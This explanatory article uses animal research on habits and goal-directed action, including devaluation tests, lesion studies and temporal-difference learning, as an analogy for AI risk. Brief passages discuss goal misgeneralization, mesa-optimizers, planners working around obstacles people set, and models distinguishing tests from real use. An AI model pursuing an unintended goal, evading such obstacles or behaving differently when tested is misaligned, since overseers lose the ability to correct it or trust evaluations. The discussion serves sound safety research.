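# Habitual and goal-directed control in animals as an analogy for AI risk

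## What is the difference between a habit and a goal-directed action, and why does it matter for AI?

Habitual control and goal-directed control are two ways that people and other animals produce actions. *Simplicity versus adaptability*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, introduces the distinction with the example of someone who has just moved house and, driving home from work without paying attention, may end up outside the old address. That drive is habitual because the familiar road triggers the familiar turns, regardless of what the driver now gains by arriving there. Once the driver notices and works out a route to the new house, the driving is goal-directed, because each turn now depends on where it leads and where the driver wants to be.

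Some writers on AI safety have borrowed this distinction from psychology. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding good results, but a trained system can pursue something other than what they intended. It might work toward this unintended goal by predicting the consequences of its actions, or it might only repeat actions that were rewarded in training. The difference could affect how much harm it causes. Psychologists have spent decades learning to tell the two apart in animals, which cannot explain their own behavior, so their methods are an obvious place to look.

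The difference is hard to see from outside. A week before moving house, a person's drive home would look the same whether they were thinking about dinner there or about nothing at all. In a 1985 paper on actions and habits, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson reported that the same activity, performed by a rat for food, can be a purposive action or a habit depending on how the rat learned it. Dickinson told them apart by changing the value of the food and watching whether the rat's behaviour changed accordingly.

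Arriving at the wrong place also doesn't prove that someone acted out of habit. A driver who copied down the wrong street number and drives there attentively is still acting toward a goal, but has a false belief about the address.

### Belief and desire

The usual definition of goal-directed action goes back to a 1990 paper by Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson, who restated it and defended it against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). On their view, an animal's action calls for an explanation in terms of what the animal thinks and wants only if experiments show that the action rests on a desire and an instrumental belief, which is a belief that the action brings about a particular outcome. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, a theory of how goals guide behaviour, calls these two conditions the desire criterion and the belief criterion.

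For the second condition, Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, require that the animal want the outcome when it chooses. Having wanted it during training is not enough, because past rewards build habits.

The inattentive driver fails the desire condition. If asked at a red light, the driver would correctly say where the road leads and that there is no reason to go there. So the driver has the right belief and the right desires, but they don't influence the steering. Heyes and Dickinson require that belief and desire together produce the action, so it isn't enough for the animal to have them.

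A pigeon in the same paper shows what failing the belief condition looks like. The bird had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then arranged things so that pecking cancelled the food. The pecking died away, since the signal no longer came before food. But once the bird stopped pecking, the food came back, the signal again predicted it, and the pecking started up again. The published record covers 40 trials and two full cycles of this, and Heyes and Dickinson write that the cycle can often go on indefinitely. A bird that acted on a belief about what pecking causes would have held back once holding back had worked. Here the success of holding back is what restored the pecking. (Strictly, this is a conditioned reaction to a signal for food and not a habit. Behaviour that fails the conditions can do so for more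 than one reason.)

Heyes and Dickinson insist on such demanding evidence because evolution fits animals to their surroundings, so behaviour with no belief or desire behind it will still look sensible in the situations the species normally meets. It can be told apart from goal-directed action only where the usual connection between action and result has broken down. They also acknowledge that if the behaviour doesn't change in such a test, the animal may be acting without regard to the outcome, or the experimenter may have altered the wrong thing.

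Hommel also warns that observers can read goals into behavior. People who watch a film of moving geometric shapes readily describe the shapes as characters with motives, and scientists are prone to do the same when they describe a rat in a maze as trying to reach a place. The goal starts as the observer's idea, and experiments are needed to find out whether anything in the rat corresponds to it. The same caution applies to software, where "the agent wants the coin" may be only a convenient shorthand.

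Researchers have since turned the two conditions into a working definition. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) defines an action as goal-directed if it can be shown to respond to changes in both its causal connection with its consequences and the value of those consequences. The article also cautions that demonstrating a habit is less straightforward than this definition suggests.

### Reward, value and planning

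The terms used to compare animals with machines come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring good results. After an action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a given point onward. For example, a dull stretch of motorway offers no immediate reward but can have a high value because it leads home.

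Under model-free control, the agent acts on stored values or stored tendencies to act, without predicting the specific outcomes of its actions. Suppose the driver's commute works this way. Turning left at the big junction has a high stored value because left turns there have led home hundreds of times. Moving house doesn't change that value. It falls only when the driver turns left and is disappointed, and one disappointment may well not lower it enough to change the driver's behavior.

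Model-based control needs a world model, an internal representation that predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. Planning means using the world model to compare the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. At the same junction, a planning driver predicts that turning left leads to the old house, where somebody else now lives, and that turning right leads to the new one. The driver therefore turns right on the first evening, without having to learn from a wasted trip.

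Planning copes much better with change than habit does, but Dolan and Dayan explain that animals sometimes do without it because it takes so much computation. A planner has to build something like a tree of possible futures, and the tree soon outgrows what attention and working memory can handle. Habits replace this computation with stored values. Those values reflect what outcomes were worth in the past, so they go out of date when the world or the animal's needs change.

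Dolan and Dayan pair model-based control with goal-directed behaviour and model-free control with habit, and they think the two pairs are probably opposite ends of a spectrum. This pairing is a theory about animals and could be wrong in places, but the definitions of model-based and model-free control don't depend on how animals behave. Mixtures of the two are also common. OIST describes an artificial agent, built by Dongqi Han and colleagues, that explores a simulated maze. When given a goal it has never trained for, the agent plans with an internal model but uses its habitual behaviours to narrow down which actions to consider.

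A policy can be a plain table of responses, but it can also include an extensive search through possible futures. The word "policy" can mislead because it sounds like a fixed routine. We can't tell whether an AI system plans just from knowing that it has learned a policy.

### Wrong goals in trained systems

An agent rewarded for one thing may later pursue something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns reward for reaching a door. During training, reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward. The agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It might go to a blue door, or it might go just as reliably to a red object.

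The second result would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguished this from ordinary failure, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings stops doing anything useful. Recent work such as *Institutional AI* (2026) still uses the term this way.

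A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that searches among options according to its own objective. The learning algorithm that produced the network also searches, looking for network settings that do well on the objective the developers specified. The two objectives can differ because training selects the network for its results and doesn't directly write an objective into it.

Goal misgeneralization is defined by behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation but behave in a way that fits some other goal. The definition explicitly does not require the system to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise describes planning agents as useful for building intuitions about the problem, but its analysis is meant to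 cover model-free policies too.

Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer, by contrast, depends on what happens inside it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so; its designer did the searching. They assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

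"Goal" has two meanings in this literature. An agent that acts entirely from habit has no goal in Heyes and Dickinson's strict sense, but it can have one in the looser behavioural sense. For example, two agents might both head for red objects in a maze. One keeps a map of the maze, compares routes and takes the best one to the nearest red object. The other has a stored tendency to move toward red patches whenever they come into view. They might earn identical scores in training, and both would count as having learned the wrong goal under the 2022 definition, but only the first satisfies anything like the belief condition.

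Using "goal" in the looser sense, we can ask whether an agent that has learned the wrong goal does more harm when it plans or when it acts from habit. This question connects the animal research to AI risk. Planning might be worse because a planner can find new ways to reach the wrong outcome, including ways around obstacles that people put in its path. But habit might be worse because a habit-driven agent does not choose its actions by predicting their results, so it carries on even when those results have become worthless or harmful.

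### Flexibility, wrong goals and danger

Inferring from an agent's flexibility that it has aims of its own requires an argument, and so does inferring from those aims that it is dangerous.

Animal researchers call behaviour flexible to the extent that it adjusts to changed circumstances without further trial and error. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed and takes another road home is flexible and has the right goal. Behaviour can also be flexible in some ways but not others. A goal-directed rat can switch to another way of getting a food, and it can stop working for the food once it no longer wants it. An artificial planner might manage only the first of these. If training has fixed its objective as "reach something red", it could keep finding new routes to red objects but never stop pursuing them.

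A system has a wrong goal when it pursues something other than what its designers intended. We can know that a system's goal is wrong without knowing how it picks its actions. We can't infer how it picks them from its competence either, because long practice can make a habit very skilful.

How dangerous an agent is depends on more than whether it plans or has a bad goal. The red-seeking agent harms nobody as long as its maze is a simulation, however well it plans. A driver who pulls out from habit at a junction where the right of way changed last week is dangerous without having a bad goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason to worry more about wrong goals than about incompetence, because a capable agent with an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. But that argument compares capable agents with incapable ones,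 so it doesn't show whether planners are more dangerous than equally capable agents that act from habit.

A fair comparison would use two agents with the same wrong goal, the same skill and the same power to affect things, differing only in how they choose their actions. This is hard to arrange because planning is part of what makes an agent capable. It is harder still with the most advanced systems, which may behave differently under test than elsewhere. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world use.

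## How do experiments tell a habit from a goal-directed action?

The driver's habit became visible only after the move, when arriving at the old address no longer had any value. Psychologists deliberately create the same situation for rats. They teach a rat to work for a food, make that food worthless to it, and watch whether the rat keeps working. This is the outcome devaluation test. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that most research on habits in this tradition relies on it.

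### The devaluation test, step by step

Experimenters first train a hungry rat in a small chamber with a lever and a recess, called the magazine, where food pellets drop. The rat learns that pressing the lever brings pellets. Experimenters usually reward only some of the presses. Watson and colleagues explain that a rat rewarded for every press would quickly stop pressing once the food stopped, leaving too few presses to measure in the later test.

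Next the experimenters take the lever away and devalue the food, for example by letting the rat eat the pellets and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, did this over five two-day cycles. On one day of each cycle, a rat had 15 minutes with one food and then received lithium chloride; on the other day, it had a second food and then received harmless salt water. Half the rats came to dislike pellets and the other half a sugar solution. Because the lever is absent throughout, sickness never follows a press, so the rat cannot learn that pressing itself is bad.

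The other way is to let the rat eat its fill. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats had an hour of unlimited access to the food they had worked for and went straight into the test. On a comparison day they had an hour with ordinary lab chow instead, so they ate freely on both days but had their fill of the lever's food on only one. This method is quick and its effect wears off, so experimenters can test the same rat both ways. Watson and colleagues warn, though, that the rat may experience being full as a change of surroundings, which could be enough to restore goal-directed control. Researchers looking for habits therefore generally use illness.

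Then the lever returns, but pressing it now produces nothing. This is the extinction test. It may seem more natural to let the rat earn the devalued pellets and see whether it stops, but a rat acting purely from habit would stop too. On the account that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and the animal keeps no record of what the reward was. Such a rat would press until nasty pellets started arriving after its presses, and these would gradually weaken the connection. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, give this as the reason for withholding the food. With no pellets to learn from, a rat can press less on account of the devaluation only by putting together two things it learned separately, that the lever brings these pellets and that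 these pellets are now unpleasant. (All rats slow down when food stops coming, so the measure is how much less they press for a devalued food than for one they still like.)

If pressing doesn't fall, the experimenters have to check that the devaluation worked, because a rat that still likes the pellets would keep pressing to get them, and this would look like a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation has led researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The usual check is a consumption test, in which the experimenters offer the food freely and see whether the animal eats it. Another is a reacquisition test, in which presses earn the food again. If the rat has an aversion to the food, it should then press less, even if it acts from habit.

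*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013) shows why such checks matter. Rats given amphetamine kept pressing in extinction, when pressing produced no food, even after the experimenters had devalued their food. But across the experiment, rats with a devalued food visited the magazine at 0.39 of their earlier rate, compared with 1.09 for rats whose food was still good, and the drug made no difference to this. Pressing also fell once it produced food again. So the amphetamine rats did dislike the food, and in extinction their dislike affected how often they went to look for it but not how often they pressed.

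### The first clear result

The earliest attempts to show an effect of devaluation on lever pressing failed. Perez and Dickinson list among them two experiments from the mid-1970s and Christopher Adams's 1980 experiment. The rats in these studies kept pressing in extinction for a food they no longer wanted. Taken at face value, this meant Thorndike was right that a rat presses a lever without any thought of what pressing it will produce.

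A year later, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the opposite in two experiments. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another regardless of pressing. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, given on separate days in the first experiment and strictly alternated within each session in the second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the first group pressed less in extinction than the control group.

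The control group makes this convincing. Its rats had also been sick and come to dislike a food from training. If sickness had made rats sluggish or less interested in food, the control rats would have slowed down just as much. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the disliked food, so the rats must have learned during training which food went with the lever. With separate days for each food, a rat might have connected one food with lever-pressing days without knowing what a press did. Alternating the foods within a session makes that explanation less plausible. Adams and Dickinson also ran reacquisition tests, which confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

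### Paying by the press or by the clock

The rats in the 1981 experiment passed a test that the rats of 1980 had failed. To explain the difference, Perez and Dickinson point to the schedule, the rule that decides which presses earn food. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of earning food. The failed experiments had all used interval schedules, on which a pellet becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it, so pressing more often earns little extra food.

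The difference is easy to see in numbers. If a rat presses $B$ times a minute, a ratio schedule delivers

$$Y = nB$$

pellets a minute, where $n$ is the chance that a press pays. With $n = 1/10$, going from 20 to 40 presses a minute raises the income from 2 pellets to 4. A common formula for an interval schedule is

$$Y = \frac{B}{tB + a}$$

where $t$ is the average interval in minutes and $a$ depends on how the animal spaces its presses. With an average interval of half a minute and $a$ set to 1, the same doubling of effort raises the income only from about 1.8 pellets a minute to about 1.9.

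Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues that compared the two schedules. The experimenters paired each rat on an interval schedule with one on a ratio schedule and matched the ratio rat's chance of a pellet per press to its partner's. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio rats but not in the interval rats. The same thing happened when the experimenters matched pellets per minute instead, so neither the chance of a pellet per press nor the rate of pellets explains the difference. Watson and colleagues cite a later experiment that found both kinds of control in a single animal. Mice pressed the same lever for the same pellets in two settings, and their pressing was goal-directed in the setting with a ratio schedule and habitual in the one with an interval schedule.

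Dickinson's explanation is that animals learn what an action does by noticing that more of it brings more of the outcome. Perez and Dickinson turned this into a model. The simulated rat remembers the last 400 seconds as twenty slices of 20 seconds each and computes the correlation between presses and pellets across the slices. That correlation, averaged with earlier experience, gives the goal-directed strength $g$. By the third simulated session $g$ had reached about 0.4 on the ratio schedule and was still close to zero on the interval schedule. A separate habit strength $h$ grows when a press pays and shrinks when it doesn't. The chance of pressing depends on the sum

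$$I g + h$$

where $I$ is 1 if the animal wants the outcome and 0 if the experimenters have devalued it. Devaluation removes $g$ from the sum and leaves $h$ alone.

Adding the two strengths also resolves a puzzle that Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, draws from Dickinson's 1985 paper. After devaluation, rats press less but don't stop. Habit alone doesn't explain why they press less, and goal-directed control alone doesn't explain why they still press at all. Butterfill's explanation is that both processes drive the same presses. The 1983 results fit this, because the ratio rats, once they had slowed down, pressed about as much as the interval rats. Incomplete devaluation can't always explain the remaining presses. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the rats had stopped eating the pellets altogether by the end of the devaluation phase, but those with an aversion still pressed sometimes.

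Animals and people respond in bursts. Reed, in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, proposes that the response that starts a burst is a habit, while those that follow within it are goal-directed. Ratio schedules produce more responses within bursts, so devaluation should reduce responding more on those schedules. Reed tested this on students playing an investment game in which one of two currencies collapsed. On a ratio schedule, the collapse reduced responding within bursts but did not change how often students started them. Nobody had yet studied devaluation this way in rats, so the proposal remains a possible alternative to the view that habitual and goal-directed strengths add together on every press.

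### Long training

In 1982 Adams reported that extended training can remove the effect of devaluation, even on ratio schedules. Rats pressed less for a devalued reward after a little training, but kept pressing after a lot. This overtraining effect is the main experimental support for the everyday idea that repetition turns actions into habits. Dickinson's 1985 paper made it central to the theory of how behaviour becomes independent of its goal. Several laboratories have since repeated the finding in rats. In mice, *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) found that devaluing a reward reduced pressing on the lever for that reward only after short training.

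In Perez and Dickinson's model, this happens because a practised rat presses at a steady rate. Early in training it presses unevenly, so some periods have many presses and many pellets and others have few of either. Once its pace is steady, there is little variation in pressing to correlate with pellets, so $g$ declines while $h$ keeps growing. The model therefore predicts that long training should not produce a habit if something keeps the pace uneven. A fixed-interval schedule keeps it uneven because animals pause after each pellet and speed up as the next one comes due. In a 2010 experiment that Perez and Dickinson cite, animals on a fixed interval were still sensitive to devaluation after long training, while animals on an unpredictable one were not.

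Although well known, the overtraining effect does not always appear. Perez and Dickinson also cite rats that stayed sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule, and experimenters have had trouble producing the effect in people. There is also no agreed amount of practice that counts as overtraining. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), overtrained mice spent seven days on the final schedule, while the comparison group spent two. Nor does insensitivity to devaluation always mean that an animal has had a lot of practice. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes a form of learning in which rats are insensitive from the start.

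In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) doubts that a fading correlation between behavior and reward fully explains habits, and notes that few experiments have tested whether it creates them during practice. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. The rats pressed about 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and 0 to 10 times outside it. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they were still sensitive to devaluation, although rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses.

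Rats did not form a habit when only about half the tones brought a pellet, but they did when every tone brought at least one, with the total number of rewarded presses held equal. The first result seems to support the correlation view, since a rat that presses and eats during the tone and does neither outside it keeps experiencing a strong correlation. The second result is harder to explain this way. Bouton suggests that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward becomes fully predictable. However, when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the chamber, rats formed a habit whether reward followed every time or half the time.

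### Two actions, and actions close to the reward

Training an animal on two actions usually keeps it goal-directed. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions, each rewarded with a different food, and did not become habitual even after extensive training. In 2010, Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson directly compared this arrangement with a single lever. One group chose between two levers, one delivering grain pellets and the other sugar solution, both on interval schedules. The other group had one lever and received the second food at the same rate without having to press for it. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the group trained with two levers. This happened even when just one lever was available in the test, so the effect came from the training rather than from having a choice during the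 test.

Perez and Dickinson explain this, too, by uneven pressing. A rat that moves between levers always has recent periods when it wasn't pressing a given lever or getting that lever's food. Hu and colleagues tested whether the rat has to choose between the levers itself. Over 15 sessions, they gave rats two levers one at a time, never both together. In the first experiment, one group worked on schedules with an average interval of 90 seconds and earned about 470 rewards. These rats pressed less on the lever for the devalued food. A group on 15-second intervals earned about 1,400 rewards and showed no such difference. The difference between the groups in sensitivity to devaluation fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.09$), so this experiment alone is weak evidence that they differed.

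The second experiment swapped the totals, giving about 470 rewards at the fast rate and 1,400 at the slow rate. The animals were sensitive to devaluation overall, with no reliable difference between groups. So two levers seem to prevent habits even without a free choice, unless rewards are both frequent and very numerous. Salient signals may weaken this effect, since the rats in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) had two responses, each with its own signal, and still became insensitive to devaluation. They returned to goal-directed control when responding was rewarded in only half of the signal's presentations.

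Timing also matters. Perez and Dickinson cite an experiment in which a 20-second delay between the press and the food abolished sensitivity to devaluation. An action's position in a sequence has a related effect. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an experiment in which 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Eight were made sick with lithium chloride straight after their one session with sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the sickness with the sugar. In extinction the next day, the rats with immediate sickness performed the second action, the one next to the reward, less often than the other rats did, but they performed the first action just as often.

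Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the final action to a conditioned reaction to reward, which requires no belief about what the action causes. The earlier action depended on the rat's own experience of the sugar as unpleasant, and in a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after being sick performed it less. An experimenter can therefore overestimate how goal-directed an animal is from a drop in responding close to the reward, or underestimate it from an unchanged response further away.

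### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation changes what an animal wants. Contingency degradation tests the belief condition more directly. Experimenters leave the food's value unchanged but deliver it as often without the action as with it, so the action no longer makes food more likely.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016) sets out the arithmetic. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods. The first press in a period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, just as it had under the original arrangement. Now, however, a period without a press also had a 1-in-20 chance of bringing a free pellet. What pressing adds is the difference between the two probabilities:

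$$P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press}) = 0.05 - 0.05 = 0$$

Suppose a rat is given enough free food that it gets as much by sitting still as by pressing a lever. Presses are still rewarded as often as before, so a habit maintained by rewarded presses has no obvious reason to weaken. An animal that presses because it believes pressing brings food should slow down. This test therefore distinguishes a belief that an action causes an outcome from a learned association between the two more cleanly than devaluation does. A rat might press less for a devalued food because pressing reminds it of the food, whether or not it believes that pressing produces it.

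Lynn Hammond ran the first test of this kind on freely pressing rats in 1980, and they largely stopped pressing when it no longer made food more likely. But they could have pressed less because they were busy eating the free pellets. Perez and Dickinson describe a solution, which is to vary which food comes free. Pressing gains the rat nothing if the free food is the same as the earned food, but if the two differ, pressing still gets it more of the earned one. In a 1998 experiment, Balleine and Dickinson found that rats pressed faster when the foods were different. Extra eating can't explain that, because both groups received free food with the same probability. *Controlling one's world* (2021) used the same comparison with marmosets working for fruit juices, and took a drop in responding when the free juice matched the earned one as the sign of goal-directed control.

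A harsher version reverses the relation, so that responding prevents the reward, as pecking cancelled the pigeon's food. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, treat contingency degradation as one of the two standard tests for habits, along with devaluation. Watson and colleagues observe that most habit researchers use only devaluation. When these researchers report a habit, they have therefore usually shown that the animal responded regardless of the food's value, but they haven't tested whether it knew what the lever did.

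The table sets the main training conditions against the result of devaluation. Response rates are from training, before the experimenters devalued anything.

| Training condition | Less responding after devaluation? | Amount of training or response rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever, ratio schedule | Yes | – | Adams and Dickinson |
| One lever, interval schedule, same chance of food per press as on a ratio schedule | No | – | Perez and Dickinson, on the 1983 experiment |
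| One lever, always available, long training | Often no | Habit possible after about 360 rewarded presses | Bouton |
| Lever pays only during a 30-second tone, and only in about half of the tones | Yes | About 1,054 rewarded presses; 30–40 presses a minute in the tone, 0–10 outside it | Bouton |
| Lever pays during every tone | No | Rewarded presses matched to a group paid in half of the tones | Bouton |
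| Two levers for two foods, free choice, interval schedules | Yes | – | Perez and Dickinson, on the 2010 experiment |
| Two levers in turn, 90-second intervals | Yes | About 470 or 1,400 rewards | Hu and colleagues |
| Two levers in turn, 15-second intervals | Yes after fewer rewards, no after more | About 470 and 1,400 rewards | Hu and colleagues |
| Food arrives 20 seconds after the press | No | – | Perez and Dickinson |
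| Last action before the reward | Yes, though perhaps as a conditioned reaction | 6.5–6.9 responses a minute | Balleine and colleagues |
| Earlier action in the same sequence | Only after tasting the devalued sugar again | 5.5–5.8 responses a minute | Balleine and colleagues |

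## How do the two kinds of control work in the brain?

The devaluation test can also show which parts of the brain each kind of control depends on. Researchers damage or silence a small region of a rat's brain and see whether the test result changes.

Most of this work concerns the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help an animal select learned actions. One part of them, the striatum, receives signals from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The prefrontal cortex is the front of that layer, and neuroscientists have long associated it with planning. *The Role of the Dorsal Striatum in Reward and Decision-Making* (Balleine, Delgado and Hikosaka, 2007) describes loops in which signals travel from an area of cortex to its own part of the striatum and back through the thalamus. One loop joins the inner side of the prefrontal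 cortex to the dorsomedial striatum, the upper part nearest the midline. Another joins the cortical areas for sensation and movement to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper part further out to the side. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) gives the caudate nucleus as the dorsomedial striatum's counterpart in monkeys and people, and the putamen as the dorsolateral striatum's.

### What damage to each region does

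In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules, which tend to produce habits. Some of the rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, and the others had undergone the same surgery without the damage. The experimenters then used lithium chloride to give some rats in each group an aversion to the sugar, and tested all the rats with the lever no longer delivering any. Among the rats with the aversion, the undamaged ones kept pressing, but those with dorsolateral damage pressed less. The aversion had cut sugar consumption by a similar amount in both groups, so the damaged rats did not simply dislike the sugar more.

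The rats with brain damage adjusted better than healthy ones to a change in the food's value, which is hard to explain as a general loss of ability. Yin and colleagues conclude that when the habit system is disabled, control reverts to the goal-directed system. The location of the damage also mattered. A second experiment also included rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, and these rats kept pressing for the devalued sugar, as undamaged rats did.

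Testing what the dorsomedial striatum does requires rats that are goal-directed to begin with, and the training in that second experiment had made even healthy rats habitual. Henry Yin and others ran experiments with goal-directed rats in 2005, and Balleine and colleagues summarise them in their review. Damage to the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum, before or after training, made the rats' choices insensitive to devaluation and to contingency degradation. Temporarily silencing neurons there with the drug muscimol had the same effect. In the dorsolateral striatum, muscimol instead made habitual rats sensitive to whether pressing still produced the food.

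The prefrontal cortex contains a similar pair of opposites, the prelimbic area and the infralimbic area just below it. In an experiment from 2003, each rat learned to press two levers in two different chambers and earned about 500 rewards on one and 50 on the other. Healthy rats pressed less for a devalued food on the briefly trained lever only. Rats with prelimbic damage were insensitive to devaluation on both levers, and rats with infralimbic damage were sensitive on both. All three groups had learned to press equally fast. (The heavily trained lever had also spent 15 sessions on an interval schedule, which the other lever never had, so the amount of practice may not be the only reason why healthy rats treated the two differently. That doesn't affect the comparison between the groups.)

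The prelimbic area seems to matter only while the rat is learning. Balleine and colleagues infer that it helps change a region it sends signals to. That region is probably the dorsomedial striatum, which the rat needs both during and after training.

Lesion studies can make this division look tidier than it is, because destroying a region is only one way of disturbing it. Damage to the rear dorsomedial striatum abolishes goal-directed control, but *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025) reports that experimentally inflaming this region in rats kept them goal-directed on an interval schedule chosen because it reliably produces habits.

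### Search and stored values

A rat that has lost one kind of control can evidently rely on the other. This raises the questions of why a brain would have both and which one controls behavior when they favor different actions. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan used reinforcement learning theory to propose answers to both questions in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*.

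They begin by describing the lever task as a small tree of situations. A rat in the chamber can press the lever or enter the magazine. If it presses, a pellet drops, and if it then enters the magazine, it gets the pellet, which is worth 1. Entering the magazine first brings nothing, and so does pressing again instead of collecting the pellet. The value of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

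where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. At the end of the trial, the value is the chance that the final situation brings a reward. An action is therefore worth as much as the best thing the animal can do next, averaged over the situations in which it might find itself.

An animal could calculate this number by tree search or look up a stored value. In tree search, the animal keeps a world model and recalculates the formula each time it has to choose. In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, a companion chapter from the same year, Daw, Niv and Dayan divide the world model into three parts: which situation follows from which action, which outcome the animal finds there, and how much it currently wants that outcome. Hunger, illness or a full stomach changes only the third part.

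The alternative is caching, in which the animal stores $Q$ for each action and keeps no record of where the number came from. It adjusts the number after each action by the temporal-difference update, which in its simplest form is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \, [\, \text{target} - Q(s,a) \,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the value moves each time. If the action ends the trial, the target is the reward. Otherwise it is the stored value of the best action available next, which stands in for everything that happens later. The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the stored value implied.

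This update is important in neuroscience because of dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into the striatum and elsewhere. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how the activity of these neurons turned out to be strikingly similar to the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. Daw, Niv and Dayan therefore placed caching in the dorsolateral striatum and its dopamine supply. They placed search in the prefrontal cortex, and probably the dorsomedial striatum as well.

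### A devalued pellet in numbers

Suppose a rat has practiced so much that pressing the lever and then entering the magazine both have a value of 1. The experimenters now make the pellets disgusting, so they are worth 0.

A rat that searches finds that entering the magazine leads to a pellet worth 0, and that pressing the lever leads to a situation where the best available action is worth 0. The values of both actions therefore drop to 0 before the rat touches the lever again.

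In a rat that relies on cached values, both numbers are still 1. The extinction test can't correct them for the new value of the pellets, because no pellets arrive. The stored values start to reflect the devaluation only when the rat's own actions produce the disgusting pellets again. Take a learning rate of 0.1. On the first such trial, the rat presses and a pellet drops. The best next action still has a stored value of 1, so there is no prediction error and the value of pressing stays at 1. The rat then enters the magazine and gets something worth 0, which moves the value of magazine entry to

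$$1 + 0.1 \times (0 - 1) = 0.9$$

On the second trial, pressing leads to a situation with a stored value of 0.9, so the value of pressing falls for the first time:

$$1 + 0.1 \times (0.9 - 1) = 0.99$$

Magazine entry drops to 0.81 on the same trial. The table continues the calculation.

| Trials with the devalued pellet | Magazine entry, cached | Lever press, cached | Either action, by search |
|---|---|---|---|
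| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0 |

Magazine entry falls below half its original value on the seventh trial, and the lever press only on the seventeenth. The loss of value spreads backwards from the pellet one action at a time, so the stored value of an early action in a long sequence can stay out of date for a long time. Likewise, the inattentive driver's turn at the big junction would be slow to change because the disappointment comes several turns later, at the front door.

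### Which controller decides

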